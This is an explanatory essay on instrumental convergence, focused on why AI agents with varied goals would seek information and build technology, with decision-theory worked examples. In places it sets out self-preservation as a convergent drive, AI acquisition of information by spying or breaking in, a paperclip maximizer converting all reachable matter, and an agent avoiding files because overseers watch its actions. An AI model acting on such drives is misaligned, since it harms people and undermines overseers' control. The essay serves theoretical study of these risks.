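# Learning about the Environment and Creating Technology as Instrumental Subgoals of AI Agents

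## The claim that most goals favour learning about the world and inventing tools

In AI theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is anything it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, favour the same instrumental subgoals. The best-known examples are self-preservation and acquiring resources. Two others are learning about the environment and creating technology, which means making a new tool, design or method that turns given inputs into wanted outputs more efficiently or makes new outputs possible. An agent that aims to make paperclips and an agent that aims to cure malaria would both benefit from knowing some chemistry and having better instruments for it,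 though neither has chemistry as its final goal.

### Goals, policies and expected utility

Suppose a woman in Los Angeles has the final goal of attending a friend's wedding in San Francisco on Saturday afternoon. Buying a plane ticket is an instrumental subgoal, which she would drop if the wedding moved to Los Angeles. Looking up the fog forecast for San Francisco airport and writing a short script that alerts her when fares fall are also instrumental subgoals. The forecast is information and the script is a tool, and she wants them only because they help her get to the wedding.

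Her plan is a policy, a rule that determines what an agent does based on what it has observed and, in some settings, the goal someone has set it. Her policy might be to read the forecast on Friday night, fly if the morning looks clear, and drive up early if it does not.

Decision theory compares policies using a utility function and a subjective probability distribution. The utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The probability distribution represents the agent's beliefs about how likely each outcome is under each policy. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a traveller is choosing between flying and driving. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late 0, while the air fare costs the equivalent of 10 and petrol 4. If she puts her chance of arriving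 on time at 0.95 by air and 0.80 by road, flying has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 and driving 0.80 × 100 − 4 = 76, so she flies.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this textbook picture to AI in a September 2007 speech, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. His agent lists its possible actions, traces the near and distant consequences of each, and takes the action most likely to meet its goals. It then updates its world model, the information it uses to predict how its environment changes, including in response to its own actions. He expected AI systems to fit the picture because departures from it are wasteful. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning fuel for no gain by her own standards. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,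 an agent with no weakness of this general kind must act as if it maximized some expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will turn itself into such a maximizer.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy differently. Engineers let a program act many times, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the policy so that actions that preceded high reward become more probable. A travel-booking program trained this way might end up checking the fog forecast because trips on which it checked earned more reward, even if nothing inside the program represents the wedding or compares expected utilities. Whether an agent checks the forecast depends heavily on its horizon, which is how far ahead its choices or its training take consequences into account. If the reward covers only the next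 minute, the agent gains nothing by spending that minute reading a forecast.

### The convergence thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

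Bostrom's thesis says "many", which is weaker than the "almost any intelligent agent" he uses a few lines earlier. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and his prediction depends on it because a better reasoner is more likely to notice what would help it. Even then, he claims to predict only that such an agent will pursue the convergent values. It may do so in ways that no human would think of.

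The "wide range of final goals" comes from the orthogonality thesis in the same paper, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of pi and maximizing paperclips. An observer who knows only that a system is highly intelligent therefore cannot infer its final goal. If its designers succeeded in building in a particular goal, or copied one from a human brain, the observer has some basis for predicting what the system will do. Otherwise, the best basis is the means that most goals share.

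### From "creativity" to separate entries on a list

Omohundro argued in his 2007 speech that agents with almost any goal, such as chess, money or world peace, would show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Creativity sounds closest to invention, but he used the word broadly, to mean the search for new subgoals that raise utility. He expected this pressure towards innovation to be strongest where goals are open-ended, and he thought that music, love and poetry could arise from it. His paper on the same argument, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes as products of the drive. Devices and processes are technology in the ordinary sense. Concepts and theorems are knowledge, but an agent can largely reach them by thinking, and the list does not include discovering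 facts about the surrounding world.

Omohundro also put inventions under drives other than creativity. He listed better algorithms, data compression and the development of nanotechnology under efficiency, and fusion reactors and space travel under acquisition: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." He gave learning about the environment no drive of its own. It was already part of his description of a rational agent, which updates its world model after acting, and it comes up again under efficiency, in a remark on memory. A memory is worth its storage space if it improves later decisions, so an agent should keep in full what it learned about tigers and compress or forget what matters less. The summary in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes creativity more narrowly, as a search for more efficient ideas that requires more computing power and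 better search algorithms. That is closer to self-improvement, a change in the agent itself so that it reasons, learns or decides better, than to the devices and poems in Omohundro's account.

In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro announced four drives, but the edited transcript describes only three and omits creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in print in February 2008, defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted" and gives a longer list. According to the paper, systems will model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, approximate rational behaviour, guard those utility functions, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The only knowledge on this list is a system's knowledge of itself. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his ten-minute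 conference talk, explains that systems would seek this knowledge because an agent that rewrites its own software without understanding it may alter its goals by accident. Invention is not listed separately, although using resources efficiently would often require it.

Bostrom's 2012 list has five headings: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He makes the positive case for information in one sentence under cognitive enhancement, writing that agents will tend to value many kinds of information for reasons similar to their reasons for valuing better reasoning. Tools have their own heading, technological perfection, which he describes at its simplest as seeking more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. A software agent would value algorithms that run its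 mental functions faster on the same hardware. An agent whose goal requires physical construction would value engineering that produces more kinds of structure, faster and more reliably, from less material and energy. He limits both claims, since acquiring knowledge and technology takes resources and an agent may have no use for some kinds of knowledge or technology.

A year later Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, classed information and much of technology as part of resource acquisition. His chess robot would want money for chess books and tutors. Systems in general would acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors, and would develop new methods for using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy. He classed better chess algorithms under efficiency, and his argument there applies to most inventions. The agent spends resources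 once to discover and install an improvement, then benefits for as long as it runs, so an improvement is worth more the earlier it is made.

Of all these lists, only the one in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the two subjects their own entries. Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, wrote much of its material on the topic. The list draws on Omohundro and Bostrom, but it has separate entries for learning about the world, carrying out relevant scientific investigations, optimizing technology and designs, and exploring possible designs before exploiting the best of them. It also has separate entries for better thinking and more computing power for thought.

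The choice of headings affects what counts as evidence. For example, an AI system that rewrote its own code to reason faster would show cognitive enhancement in Bostrom's sense, but this would not be evidence either way about whether it tries to learn about its surroundings.

### What makes a strategy convergent

Arbital's opening example is an explorer on a distant planet who finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She can't tell what the structure is for, but she concludes that somebody built it, because moving energy efficiently would help with a huge range of purposes. Diamonds and paperclips are made of different materials, but the best way to carry energy to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory. Plans with very different goals can share many of their early steps, which is the main reason to expect technology to be a convergent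 subgoal.

Stated formally, let Π be the set of policies open to an agent, and let X be some class of them, for example all those that include learning about the environment. For a goal with utility function Uₖ, the best policy πₖ is the one with the highest expected utility:

πₖ = argmax E[Uₖ | π], over all π in Π

Calling X convergent means claiming that, for most goals k, the best policy πₖ is in X. The best policies for making paperclips and for making diamonds will differ in detail, but they only need to be in the same class.

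"Most" requires some way of counting goals. Arbital suggests taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language, keeping those that can serve as tractable utility functions, and asking whether at least 90 per cent of them have their best findable policy in X, the set of policies that follow the strategy in question. This makes the claim precise but hardly tests it. Arbital admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and the verdict rests on intuition about what the count would show. The goals that people give to machines are also not a random draw from short programs, so what holds for most short programs may not hold for most of those goals.

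A convergent strategy must do better than the alternatives to it, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital illustrates this with the wedding guest, who could reach San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. This works much better than staying at home, but it is a bad plan if another seller charges $400. Bostrom says only that attaining a convergent value raises the chances of success, without specifying the comparison, so Arbital's requirement is stricter. It is easy to show that a paperclip maker with a survey of iron deposits does better than an idle one, but harder to show that it does better than one that skips the survey and spends the same effort running the machines it already has.

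Broad strategies pass this test more easily than narrow ones. For most goals, it is hard to think of a better plan that involves acquiring no resources, but easy to think of a better plan than mining them with pickaxes. Similarly, "learn what bears on the goal" is much more likely to pass than "build a telescope", though it is also much less useful for predicting what the agent will do next. Narrow strategies are still useful in the argument because they set a minimum for how well the agent should do. If spreading out and converting all reachable matter would yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips, then an unopposed superintelligent paperclip maximizer should make at least that many, by whatever means. Anyone who expects it to trade with humans and respect their property instead has to show how that would produce more.

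The claim is also about what agents do by default, so it allows exceptions. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not lay superconducting cable, and engineers might deliberately build systems that avoid a strategy most other systems would follow. Arbital treats convergence as a property of the space of possible agents, so the claim does not predict what any particular laboratory will build.

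### Buying tickets without a ticket-buying drive

Arbital compares every convergent subgoal to buying a plane ticket. Airline passengers buy tickets because they want to be in a certain place and expect the ticket to get them there, not because they share a special urge to buy tickets, and they stop when the trip falls through. Similarly, an agent that selects its policy purely for the number of paperclips will study metallurgy if the best policy includes it, even though its utility function has no term for knowledge. It will stop studying once more facts would no longer help it make paperclips, whereas an agent that valued facts for their own sake might carry on.

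Chess programs treat pawns this way. They appear to protect them for most of a game, then sacrifice one because doing so leads to mate. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for a related reason. It suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want.

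Agents can still have separate drives towards these subgoals. Natural selection gave humans a curiosity that doesn't depend on calculating how useful a fact will be, and Arbital allows that some ways of developing AI might have a similar result. It also describes how, if programmers add computing power and a system's results improve, training may reinforce whatever behaviour went along with having more of it. The system would then repeat that behaviour because it had worked in the past, whether or not it could predict that it would work again.

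### Having, being able to get, and seeking

Bostrom argues from the benefit of attaining something to the conclusion that agents will pursue it. Philosophers have questioned that step, and checking it against real systems requires separating three claims that people often conflate in everyday speech: that the wedding guest already knows the forecast, that she can look it up, and that she does look it up, unprompted, when it could change her plans.

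A language model whose training text included a large library of chemistry has knowledge of chemistry, but it did nothing to obtain it, since its developers chose the text. If they connect the model to a laboratory robot, it may be able to learn facts that weren't in the library. The convergence thesis predicts only information seeking, which means acting in order to learn something. The model seeks information if it uses time and materials on an experiment that nobody asked for because the result would help with its task.

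A robot with a drill bolted to its arm has a tool, but it may or may not be able to design and make a better one. If it can, it shows a tendency to create technology when it stops drilling to make a better drill on jobs long enough for the new drill to save more time than it takes to make, and keeps drilling on shorter jobs.

An AI system can have the ability to learn about its environment or make tools without the tendency to do so, and vice versa. A system that could run informative experiments may never run one because its policy already earns full reward without them, while another may interact with everything it can reach and learn nothing useful. Researchers can measure ability by instructing a model to write a program and checking whether the program works. To measure tendency, they have to leave the model free to do the task by hand and vary how much a program would help.

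## When information is worth having

Whether an agent has reason to look something up depends on how much better it would decide afterwards and on what the looking costs. Decision theorists measure the benefit as the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding well with a piece of information, minus the expected result of deciding well without it. Suppose an observation has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, and the agent then chooses an act a. The value of the observation is

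VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ E[U | a, eₖ] − maxₐ E[U | a]

In the first term, the agent sees the result before acting, so it can pick the best act for each result. The formula then averages over the results, weighted by their probabilities. In the second term, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility given what it knows now.

### A prize in one of two boxes

Suppose a prize worth 100 is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and the agent may open one box. Without more information, it opens A, for an expected value of 60. A perfect test would let it find the prize every time, raising the expected value to 100, so the test is worth 40.

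Suppose the test is right only 80 per cent of the time, wherever the prize is. It points to A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the agent's probability for A then rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. It points to B with probability 0.44, and the agent's probability for B then rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. In both cases the agent does best to open the box the test points to. Its expected payoff with the test is 80, which makes the test worth 20.

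The same test is worth nothing to an agent that starts out 90 per cent sure of A. If the test points to B, the probability of A falls from 0.9 to about 0.69, and A is still the better bet. If it points to A, the agent opens A with more confidence. The agent expects 90 with or without the test, and would expect only 80 if it always opened the box the test pointed to. A perfect test would still be worth 10 to this agent. Accurate, relevant and free information therefore has no value if the agent would act the same way whatever the result.

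### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the question behind the proof to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its probability of winning from the jockey's name alone, or from everything she knows about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why she should prefer the one based on more. Good's answer is that she can expect to do better with more evidence.

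The box example shows how the proof works. Each entry in the table below is the percentage chance that both the test gives that result and the prize is in the box opened.

| Act | Test points to A | Test points to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Open B | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Without the test, the agent has to commit to a single row, and the better row totals 60. With the test, it can take the larger entry in each column, which gives 48 + 32 = 80. Taking the largest entry in every column can never total less than the best row, because that row supplies one of the entries on offer in each column. In general, let f(a, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act a given that result. Then

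Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k)

The left side is the expected utility of observing and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing now. The inequality holds for any utility function and any number of acts and results. The two sides are equal only when one act is best, or ties for best, after every possible result. With the prior of 0.9, the entries for opening A are 72 and 18 and those for opening B are 2 and 8, so opening A is better after either result.

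Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total net income. If it can set a different tax regime in each state, it does at least as well as with one regime for the whole country, since it could choose the same regime everywhere. They also stress that the gain is only in expectation. In the first box example, the test draws the agent away from the right box with probability 0.12 and away from the wrong one with probability 0.32. The test is worth having because the second probability is larger, but an unlucky agent will still regret taking it.

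Ramsey proved a version of Good's result earlier, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note from the 1920s published long after his death (Ramsey 1990). Torsell finds a related argument about repeated bets in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that Good's theorem needs only weak assumptions. It applies even when new evidence makes a claim more probable without settling it, and even when an agent changes its mind just by thinking. The agent only has to regard the coming change as genuine learning, which implies that its present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to hold afterwards. Since the theorem supports thinking longer for the same reason that it supports looking around, it can't be used to predict which of the two an agent will do.

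Skyrms also spells out assumptions that Good left implicit. One is that observing doesn't change the facts. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. Another is that the agent expects to use the evidence well. Someone who updates correctly but then compulsively picks the worst option would do better to stay uninformed. An AI system that makes worse choices when given more material would also fail this condition, even if the material were sound.

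### Sources that are better for every goal

Good's theorem compares having information with having none. The mathematician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision. He defined an experiment as a rule that gives the probability of each possible result in each possible state of the world. Under the definition given in Kosenko (2021), one experiment is more informative than another if every expected-utility maximizer either prefers it or is indifferent between the two.

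By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. This means someone who had only the first result could simulate the second experiment by adding random noise, without knowing the true state. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a test that is right 80 per cent of the time with one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Reversing the better test's answer at random one time in three produces the worse test, because 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6. No random alteration of the worse test's answers produces the better test.

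Half of the theorem is easy to prove. An agent with the better source can add the noise itself and then follow whatever rule it would have used with the worse source, so it does at least as well. The harder half is that if no such noise exists, the supposedly worse source is better for some decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy half in general and the harder half for two states of the world, and extended the harder half beyond two states in 1953. Good's theorem follows as a special case, since a source that gives the same result in every state is a garbling of every other source.

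Information serves all goals in this precise sense. If a sharp map and a blurred copy of it cost the same, no agent has reason to prefer the copy, whether it wants paperclips or a cure for malaria. But the theorem does not rank a survey of iron deposits against a survey of mosquito breeding sites, since adding noise to one will not produce the other. The paperclip maker would buy the first and the malaria researcher the second. Blackwell's ordering also allows for indifference, so the paperclip maker may have no use for even the sharpest map of mosquitoes. Together, the two theorems show that free information harms no goal under their assumptions, but not that most goals benefit from any particular piece of it.

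### Costs, irrelevant facts and expert advice

An agent usually has to give something up to get information. Ahmed and Salow list money, time and other opportunities, and Bostrom adds storage and processing. An agent should acquire information only if it is worth more than everything given up for it, and its worth depends on what the agent already knows. In the box example with a prior of 0.6, a perfect test is worth 40 at the start. After the 80 per cent test, a perfect test is worth only about 14 if the first result pointed to A, and about 27 if it pointed to B.

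The same reasoning applies to correcting errors. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom notes that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone and saves the effort of removing it. He also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. If an expert will tell it for free where the prize is, running its own test adds nothing. Such an agent still seeks information by asking for it, but an observer who looked only for experiments and stored facts would miss this.

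These limits apply to nearly every decision. An agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach has no use for most facts about the beach, such as who owns it or which birds nest there. Learning them would take time it could spend counting.

### Goals and other agents that reward ignorance

Some agents have reason to refuse free information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because the novel is suspenseful. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and make her prefer the biography, so she does better not to look. Good's proof assumes that learning a fact leaves the value of each option unchanged, but learning who the villain is makes the novel worth less to her. Wheeler calls it Bayesian "lore" that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves a hidden cost of learning. This case fits if spoiling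 the book counts as a cost.

Final goals that involve not knowing something are probably a small share of all possible goals, but people sometimes have good reasons to build them in. For example, a system may have to analyse a drug trial without knowing which patients received the drug.

Other agents can also make knowledge harmful. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that free public information can leave everyone worse off by destroying the chance to insure. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will ruin one of their fields, equally likely to be either, and that the other field will yield 100 sacks of grain. Without a forecast, they can agree to split the harvest, so each is sure of 50 sacks. If a public forecast reveals which field will flood before they agree, the farmer whose field is safe will refuse to share. Before such a forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance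 of 100 sacks or none. If a farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he receives, so that extra sacks matter less the more he has, the forecast lowers each farmer's expected utility from about 7.1 to 5.

Knowing the forecast is harmful here because it changes what the other farmer will agree to. A farmer who saw the forecast secretly would gain, because he could sign only when his own field was going to flood, giving him an expected utility of about 8.5. Bostrom notes that the formal model behind Good's theorem assumes that agents are not transparent to one another.

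Strategic ignorance can protect an agent when others know about it. If robbers know that a bank clerk doesn't have the combination to the safe, they have no reason to threaten the clerk for it, so the clerk is safer without it. Similarly, an AI agent may have a reason to leave some files closed, whatever they contain, if its overseers can see which files it opens.

A prediction can have a similar effect. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a man will choose unaided and puts $1 in that box. If he trusts her skill, he can choose on a whim and expect to get the dollar. Someone else then offers him a note naming the box with the money, and he believes the note is 90% likely to be right. If he reads the note, he will follow it, and his expected payoff will drop to 90 cents.

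### Decision theories that allow agents to refuse free evidence

Good's theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what the act is evidence of, even when the act could not cause it. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that such an agent may refuse free information. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an experimenter predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. The evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. If it could look inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines to look.

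Risk-averse theories create a different exception. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a version of decision theory in which a rational agent may give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility theory allows. Ahmed and Salow use a draw from the numbers 1 to 100 to explain how such preferences conflict with Good's theorem. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11 and $1 million on 12 to 100. If both options instead pay nothing on 12 to 100, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Expected utility theory forbids this combination because the only change is to a prize that both options share.

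Suppose such a person can learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, her options pay the same, so her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, the two problems become identical, and she will have the same preference in both. In at least one problem, she will then be willing to take an option she originally rejected, so she would rather choose without the evidence in that problem. Defenders of expected utility reply that a bookmaker could charge her to stay ignorant. Her defenders answer that such bookmakers hardly exist and that she could avoid them.

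Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample keeps expected utility but relies on a disputed view of observation. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point to 60 positions, and a glance only narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, when it is odd. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1, an observer who glances first will always buy the losing bet. The example only works if she can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave her, since otherwise she could work out the true position. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

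Ahmed and Salow replace Good's principle with the principle that a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent can do this by learning the answer, or sometimes by using a device instead. For example, it can program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, without ever finding out what that is. Similarly, someone who installs a thermostat benefits from information about the temperature whether or not she ever reads the dial.

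These exceptions matter for the foundations of decision theory, but they depend on unusual choices or contested theories. In practice, information is far more often not worth having because it takes too many resources to get or is irrelevant to the agent's decisions.

### One task or many

An agent that wants information may want very little of it. In Arbital's account, a pure paperclip maximizer would value each fact by how much it helps make paperclips, so it need not study widely. If each goal requires only a few facts, and those facts differ from goal to goal, then each agent will learn only a little. So even if most agents would seek information, we need a further premise about the range of tasks an agent faces to conclude that most would learn about their environment in general.

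Suppose there are ten possible tasks. Each task has a special fact that saves 40 units on that task and nothing on the others, and one general fact saves 8 units on every task. Learning each fact takes 5 units, and savings from different facts add together.

- An agent settled on one task learns the general fact and one special fact, and ignores the other nine.
- An agent that will get one task at random, and has to do its learning beforehand, learns only the general fact. Each special fact has a one-in-ten chance of saving 40, which makes it worth 4, less than it costs.
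- An agent that will do all ten tasks learns all eleven facts.

Uncertainty about the future therefore favours general knowledge, and a large number of tasks favours both general and special knowledge. If the agent in the second case could wait until it knew its task, it would learn the relevant special fact then. Learning in advance makes sense only if learning later would take more time or resources, or be impossible.

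Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal whose needs shrink. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Many simple software agents resemble the settled sea squirt because they do one job in surroundings that hardly change. The premise is more plausible for an agent with an open-ended goal. Making as many paperclips as possible over centuries would involve mining, transport, energy and repairs, in conditions that nobody could list in advance. A single final goal can therefore require broad knowledge if it involves enough varied work. Whether doing such work well also requires a model of the environment is a separate question.

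### Exploring and exploiting

In the examples so far, the agent learns first and acts afterwards. When it makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, it often has to learn by acting, and each experiment means giving up the reward it could have had by doing what already works. Exploring means trying unfamiliar options to find out how good they are, and exploiting means choosing the best option known so far.

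Suppose a machine reliably produces 50 paperclips an hour. A new machine will produce either 80 an hour, with probability 0.3, or 30 an hour, with probability 0.7, and one hour's trial will show which. On average the new machine makes 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 in its first hour, so an agent with one hour left should use the old one. If there are n hours left, the agent can try the new machine for an hour, keep it if it turns out to be the good one, and otherwise switch back. The expected gain over never trying it is

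9n − 14

With one hour left, this is a loss of 5. With two hours left it is a gain of 4, and with ten hours left it is a gain of 76. Each hour of delay reduces the gain by 9, so if the trial is worth running, the agent should run it immediately. For the same reason, an early invention is worth more than a late one.

The value of trying the new machine depends heavily on the agent's horizon. Suppose the agent will run indefinitely but values each hour's output at a fixed fraction of the previous hour's. It will try the new machine only if that fraction is above 5/14, or about 36 per cent. Below that, it will keep using the old machine forever, even though it has the same final goal and beliefs as a more patient agent. An observer could not conclude from this choice that the agent was unable to learn.

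Real exploration is usually harder than this. If the machines' output varies from hour to hour, one trial isn't enough to tell which is better, and the agent has to judge when to stop testing. If the machines wear out or the environment changes, old results become less useful and exploring again may be worthwhile. Some trials are also irreversible. If starting the new machine had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the whole factory, an agent with ten hours left would lose an average of 0.2 × 500 = 100 paperclips by trying it, and gain an average of only 0.8 × 76, or about 61. A longer horizon would not help, because it would increase the expected loss as well as the expected gain.

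## Why a wide range of tasks requires a model of the environment

An agent that must handle many different tasks has reason to learn many things, but it could learn them as habits, each linking a situation to an action that works there. For example, a courier can learn to turn left at the church without knowing where the road to the right leads. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether habits are enough for such an agent or whether it also needs a world model.

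### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) summarizes his position as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations of the world. A simple robot vacuum cleaner works this way. It drives until its bumper touches something, then turns. If someone moves a chair, the robot has no map to correct and simply finds the chair by bumping into it.

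The opposing view is that flexible behaviour needs stored predictions. A robot asked to fetch a cup from another room can sense the doors in front of it but not what it would find behind each one. Unless it already has some information about that, it will have to search. A defender of Brooks can reply that a robot with enough well-chosen habits would still go through the right door. The dispute then depends on whether a set of habits broad enough to serve many new goals would itself amount to a model.

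Engineers can build agents with or without an explicit model of the environment. A model-based agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to plan, so their accuracy limits its performance, and accurate models of real surroundings are hard to learn. A model-free agent learns directly which actions work. Developers have built model-free agents that generalize across many tasks, which Richens and colleagues cite as support for Brooks's view. However, they also cite studies that found signs of implicit models inside such agents.

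Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues define a world model more narrowly, as an estimate, within a known margin of error, of how likely each next state of the environment is, given its current state and the agent's action. A record of only the current state would not meet this definition.

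### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem famous for the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If the slogan were true in the ordinary sense of "model", it would settle the dispute against Brooks.

According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem establishes much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes the entropy (unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model in which the action for each state represents that state.

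Suppose a caretaker has to keep a cellar at a steady temperature. The cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather if the door is shut, but its temperature varies if the door is open. The best policy is to keep the door shut every day. This policy is deterministic, so on Conant and Ashby's interpretation it is a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about the weather. Even a regulator that responds differently to different states may only classify them. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees distinguishes cold from warm without predicting how the temperature will change.

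### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues replace the regulator's single task with a large set of tasks. Their environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses one of at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees the true state and can reach any state from any other.

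The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and the number of steps in a sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might aim either to repair a machine, through a series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

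An agent in this setting is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes that it is reasonably competent at every goal up to depth n, compared with the best possible policy for that goal:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy for a goal would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this theorem does not assume that the agent has consistent preferences. It also applies regardless of how the agent was designed or trained.

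Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001, so ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times the depth. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, still has a bound of 0.1 if it meets that standard on goals of depth 501.

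The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02 even for a perfect agent, or twice P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. A rough model that mainly covers common outcomes can therefore be enough for agents with limited horizons.

### How either-or goals reveal predictions

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a factory robot can pull a lever that releases a part with probability 0.3, and that it can return to the lever as often as it likes. Its goal is to do one of two things:

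- press a green button, then get at most k parts from ten pulls; or
- press a red button, then get more than k parts from ten pulls.

The robot's first press commits it to one alternative and so shows which one it is pursuing. The binomial distribution gives the chances of success.

| k | Green: at most k parts | Red: more than k parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
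| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best policy presses red for k = 0, 1 and 2, then green from k = 3 upwards. An observer who knows only which button the robot presses for each k can divide the switch point, 3, by the ten pulls to get an estimate of 0.3.

A less competent robot yields a less exact estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose either button as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. More pulls would narrow this range, because the share that succeed tends to get closer to 0.3 as the number of pulls grows. Ten pulls correspond to a depth of 21, because each pull adds two steps (reaching and pulling the lever, then the outcome) and the button adds one.

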